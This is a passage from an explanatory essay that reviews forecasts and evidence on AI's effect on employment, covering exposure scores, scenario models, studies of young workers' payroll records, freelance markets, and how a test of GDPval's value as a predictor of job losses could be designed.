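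Narayanan and Kapoor also think that benchmarks mislead people about how useful AI is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work requires skills that are harder to measure. GDPval is a better test in this respect because its tasks come from actual work, though the objection still applies to the work it leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time supervising AI, so they expect jobs to change more than disappear.

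People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, according to the Chicago Booth Review, but use within firms was still shallow in 2026. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and they assume that AI does only about 10% of the work it could do.

### The case for full automation

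Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize in 2025. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents practice office work, and its stated aim is to automate the entire economy. The founders accept that current models lack many skills a job requires, such as staying on course for weeks or coordinating with colleagues, but they think AI can learn these with the right training.

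If the founders are right, most of the obstacles above don't apply to work done at a computer. An AI that can do everything a remote worker does leaves no tasks for people that could become more valuable. The firm doesn't need to redesign itself either, because the AI can join meetings and answer email in the worker's place. The founders also argue that competition favors full replacement, since a firm that still pays people to supervise AI has higher costs than one that doesn't. Acemoglu disagrees. In *AI agents are not your coworkers*, published by MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, he calls marketing agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition" and says developers should design them to improve human capabilities.

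In 2025 Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, thought the full automation of remote work was about two decades away. He and Narayanan could therefore agree about the next few years and still disagree completely about AI's long-term future.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that AI differs from earlier machines because it is improving quickly at most kinds of mental work at once, so a displaced bookkeeper who retrains for another office job may find AI already doing it. He adds that developers soon fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave some tasks to people.

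Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied in 2025 that firms usually hire more people when they become more productive. That is true of many firms, particularly growing ones, but it doesn't address Amodei's point about where displaced workers would go. New occupations are a better answer. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that US statistical agencies didn't recognize "data scientist" as a job before 2018. They also warn that new work usually goes to different people from those who lost the old work, and they take seriously the possibility that human expertise will lose all economic value. Amodei's company sells AI and Huang's sells the chips it runs on, so both men have a commercial interest in their forecasts.

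### Which assumptions separate the camps?

Korinek, Jones and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, put the competing views into a single model of the US economy. The model covers three scenarios for 2030, without assigning them probabilities. They compare the modest scenario to Acemoglu's estimate, and the extreme one to work such as a growth model by Erdil and others. They define cognitive jobs as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which make up about 62% of US employment.

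| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
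| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first, second and fourth rows gives the share of all work that AI automates, which is 2% in the modest scenario, 9% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one. Greater capability accounts for a factor of only 2.5 in the 13.5-fold rise from modest to extreme. The remaining factor of 5.4 comes from firms using AI more widely and letting it work alone more often. Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about capability, so people who agree on what the scores mean could still expect very different numbers of lost jobs.

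Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment fits only the extreme scenario, which also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people and that displaced office workers find it unusually hard to change occupations. Unemployment in that scenario also depends on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjust immediately, they end up more than 42% below where they would be without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

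Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts.

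## Have measures of what AI can do predicted who loses work?

Economists rated occupations by what AI could do in them long before GDPval, and some of those ratings are now old enough to compare with what happened to employment. These ratings have had some success in identifying which workers would have a harder time, but very little in predicting how many jobs would disappear.

### How to build an exposure score

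Many current studies use the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. For each O*NET task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A task counts as 1 if the model could do this alone, as ½ if it would need extra software built around it, and as 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average:

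$$\beta = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}N_2}{N}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of tasks in the first two groups and $N$ is the total. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which eight count fully and six count half, scores 0.55. That doesn't mean AI could do 55% of the work, because halving the time for a task still leaves half of it, and some tasks take up far more of the week than others.

Exposure scores and GDPval both draw on O*NET and measure what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. But GDPval's graders compare finished files, while Eloundou's raters judged each task using only a short description and their own idea of what a model could do. Exposure scores cover more work, with nearly every US occupation included, compared with 44 in GDPval.

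Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to get closer to actual performance by simulating a worker who uses a chatbot for each step of a task, then adding up the time saved. They estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. But people made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from limits inherent to chatbots, such as having no body, the main obstacles were privacy rules and proprietary systems.

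### The 47% forecast

The best-known exposure estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They defined high risk as a probability above 70%. To estimate the probabilities, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those labels from nine O*NET ratings of job requirements that were hard to automate, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and applied it to 702 occupations.

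This method treats each occupation as a whole that machines either can or can't do. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) instead used a survey that asked individual workers what they did. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only about a quarter of those clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues estimated from the tasks people reported that 9% of US jobs were at high risk, using the same 70% threshold.

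US payroll employment rose from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025, so far fewer than 47% of jobs disappeared. But Frey and Osborne had estimated what would become technically possible, so this is a fairer test of the people who quoted their figure as a forecast of job losses. Their ranking of occupations by risk predicted employment better. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021), at the OECD, found that across 21 countries, employment in the occupations most at risk grew 6% between 2012 and 2019, compared with 18% in those least at risk.

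Other parts of the ranking also look less plausible now. Frey and Osborne gave both writers and application software developers about a 4% chance of automation because both jobs seemed to depend on creativity, but language models turned out to be good at writing and programming.

### What the big numbers count

International bodies, banks and consultancies still publish estimates of this kind. The most quoted include the International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), the International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (2024), the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2023*, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) and the McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, Robots, and Us* (2025).

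| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | 25% of workers worldwide, 3.3% in the top category | Workers in occupations with some exposure to generative AI |
| IMF | 40% of jobs worldwide, 60% in rich countries | Exposed jobs, including those where AI would mostly help the worker |
| OECD | 27% of jobs in member countries | Jobs in the occupations at highest risk from all automation technologies |
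| Goldman Sachs | 6–7% of US workers | Workers displaced if firms adopt AI widely |
| McKinsey | 57% of US working hours | Hours that existing AI and robots could in theory automate |

None of these figures counts jobs lost. Only Goldman Sachs estimates displacement, and its figure depends on an assumption about adoption. McKinsey's 57% is the share of work hours that machines could take over in principle, and the ILO's 3.3% is the share of people in occupations where almost all tasks are exposed, so both could be right.

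### The youngest workers

The most discussed evidence of actual losses comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, through June 2026 and divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou's scores.

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%. Firms hired fewer young workers but didn't dismiss them at a faster rate, and base pay hardly changed.

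Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these descriptive facts and don't claim that AI caused them. Another possible cause is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. They reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. In their regressions, employment of young workers fell about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of jobs relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for interest rates doesn't change that gap. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how employment responded to rates before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods.

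Critics also objected that the decline began too early for AI to be the cause, when few firms had done much with ChatGPT. The Stanford group partly conceded this in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They report that once they allow for each firm's overall hiring, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably contributed to the earlier part. A 2024 start fits better with AI as a cause. But after the group cleaned its data for the August revision, the estimates that adjust for firms' hiring depended more on how it ran the analysis.

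Over-hiring during the pandemic is a third possible explanation for the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that leaving out technology firms and computer occupations makes little difference. They also report that, relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell about 30. Over-hiring can explain the first 13 points of that fall, which only reversed the earlier rise, but it can't easily explain the other 17.

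Education is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The authors answer that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, since models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. That is plausible, but the payroll data can't separate such an effect from something else that hurt graduates.

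The ADP firms also aren't typical. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree, at 23 and 21 points. So the decline looks real in white-collar industries, but the 19% isn't a good estimate for young workers in general.

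### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is responsible, the losses should be larger at firms that use it, but in Denmark they aren't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had done no better or worse than similar workers who didn't. The data rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours.

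Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. The work itself did change. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their jobs.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, though the records end in December 2024, when people mostly used chatbots rather than agents. Comparing firms would also miss any effect that reached them all. For example, firms without AI may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected to adopt it soon. US studies are less reassuring. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment dropped sharply at firms that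 adopted AI while senior employment hardly moved. However, they identified adopters from job postings, which may not show who uses the tools.

A more recent paper, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), measures each listed US company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in their use. It then examines 34.8 million job postings. Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, in September 2025. Over the next six months, postings grew 4.7% less at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

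A share price reflects everything investors expect of a company, and some of those expectations could slow hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, there was no significant difference in the growth of job postings between the two groups of companies before the release. Borri and colleagues also found that the occupational scores, including Eloundou's, did little to predict changes in companies' postings.

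### What national statistics show

The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the US labor market using the government's monthly household survey, finds little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. A follow-up that accounted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations reached the same conclusion. In 2025 the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found unemployment rising faster among the least exposed workers, though it cautioned that they differ from more exposed workers in education.

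Later studies are more mixed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. These workers aren't losing jobs faster, but they take longer to find new ones, which fits the payroll study. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) also finds larger falls in job finding and job switching among highly exposed workers. New York Fed economists, however, found little link between exposure and falling job postings. According to Fortune (2026), they also found that postings for highly exposed roles began to drop before ChatGPT's release.

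Two studies of new graduates report different but compatible findings. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that employment among graduates of the most exposed majors initially fell by 5 percentage points and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. An average over all graduates hides differences between majors, and unemployment figures don't count a programmer who takes a job in a shop.

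Overall employment shows no sign of a collapse. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). HRD America reported that payrolls then fell by 6,000 in November, with unemployment at 4.0%. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025, under 5% of all announced cuts. But layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment, because some employers may prefer to blame AI than admit to weak sales, and the count leaves out firms that simply stop hiring junior workers.

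### Work sold by the piece

A client who buys a product description or a logo can switch to AI without dismissing anyone or reorganizing a department. This kind of work lacks most of the obstacles that can keep AI from replacing a job even when it can do the tasks, and losses of work appeared within months.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) compared freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Those who offered writing and editing got 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected fields, and earned 5.2% less. Highly rated freelancers fared no better. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) found that within eight months of the release, postings on a large freelance platform for work that ChatGPT could do had fallen 21% relative to postings for work less suited to it, such as audio and video services. Postings for writing fell the most, by about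 30%.

These declines came years before any agent could complete 3% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, which excludes writing. Clients only needed a model that was good enough at the specific task they wanted done, even if it couldn't do freelance work in general.

Translators have faced machine competition for longer. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 US local labor markets by their use of Google Translate. Where use rose by one percentage point more, translators' employment grew about 0.7 points less. They estimate that the occupation still grew between 2010 and 2023, but added 28,000 fewer US jobs than it would have without Google Translate. Generative AI may have a larger effect. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to it, although those who had lost work were probably more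 likely to respond.

### Automating and augmenting use

A task gets the same exposure score whether AI would replace the worker or help them. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, counts use as automation when the user hands over a whole task and as augmentation when the user works through it with Claude.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automation, augmentation and total use in one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10% lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation. Augmentation had no significant association with growth for this group, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. The link with automation weakens steadily with age. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, so it is the study's strongest hint that AI is involved. But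 this is a correlation, and the direction is uncertain because people may automate the tasks that were already easiest to hand over, which are often the ones juniors do.

Automation seems to be gaining on augmentation. In Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, 57% of use was augmentation and 43% was automation. By September, automation was slightly ahead in the consumer app, at 49% to 47%, and made up 77% of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software. OpenAI doesn't publish the same split. The closest figure is from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, which found that 56% of work-related messages asked ChatGPT to produce something rather than give information or advice. Some of that is augmentation, since people often rewrite what they get.

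Agents have since shifted AI use further towards delegation. On OpenRouter, a service that offers access to hundreds of models, Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of all text processed rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. This rise overstates the change in how people use AI, because a typical agent request uses about five times as much text as an ordinary one.

### What a test of GDPval would take

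No published study seems to have compared GDPval's scores for individual occupations with later employment or hiring. Wan and colleagues show that their cheaper benchmarks predict those scores, but they don't examine employment.

The published scores are too imprecise for such a test. Each occupation has only five public tasks, so with a win-or-tie rate around 85%, chance in the choice of tasks alone could give an occupation's score a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Using all 30 tasks would reduce that to about 7. Even with no error in the scores, a correlation across 44 occupations would have to reach about 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance. OpenAI also chose only predominantly digital occupations, so the test would lack the comparison with workers such as bricklayers and waiters that exposure studies rely on. Wan and colleagues' approach could extend the scores to the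 rest of the economy, but they would be somewhat less realistic.

The employment data would have to distinguish between occupations, between age groups, and between hiring and layoffs. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that government household surveys are hard to use for tracking even a single occupation, such as computer programmers. Researchers would therefore probably need payroll records like ADP's. They would also have to adjust for each industry's growth, which BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* calls the main factor in an occupation's growth, and for the education and pre-2022 trends that complicate the Stanford results.

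The most convincing study would record GDPval scores first and then track employment. If employment fell most in the occupations where models had improved most, and the scores predicted this better than Eloundou's ratings, then grading real output would have improved on asking people to guess.
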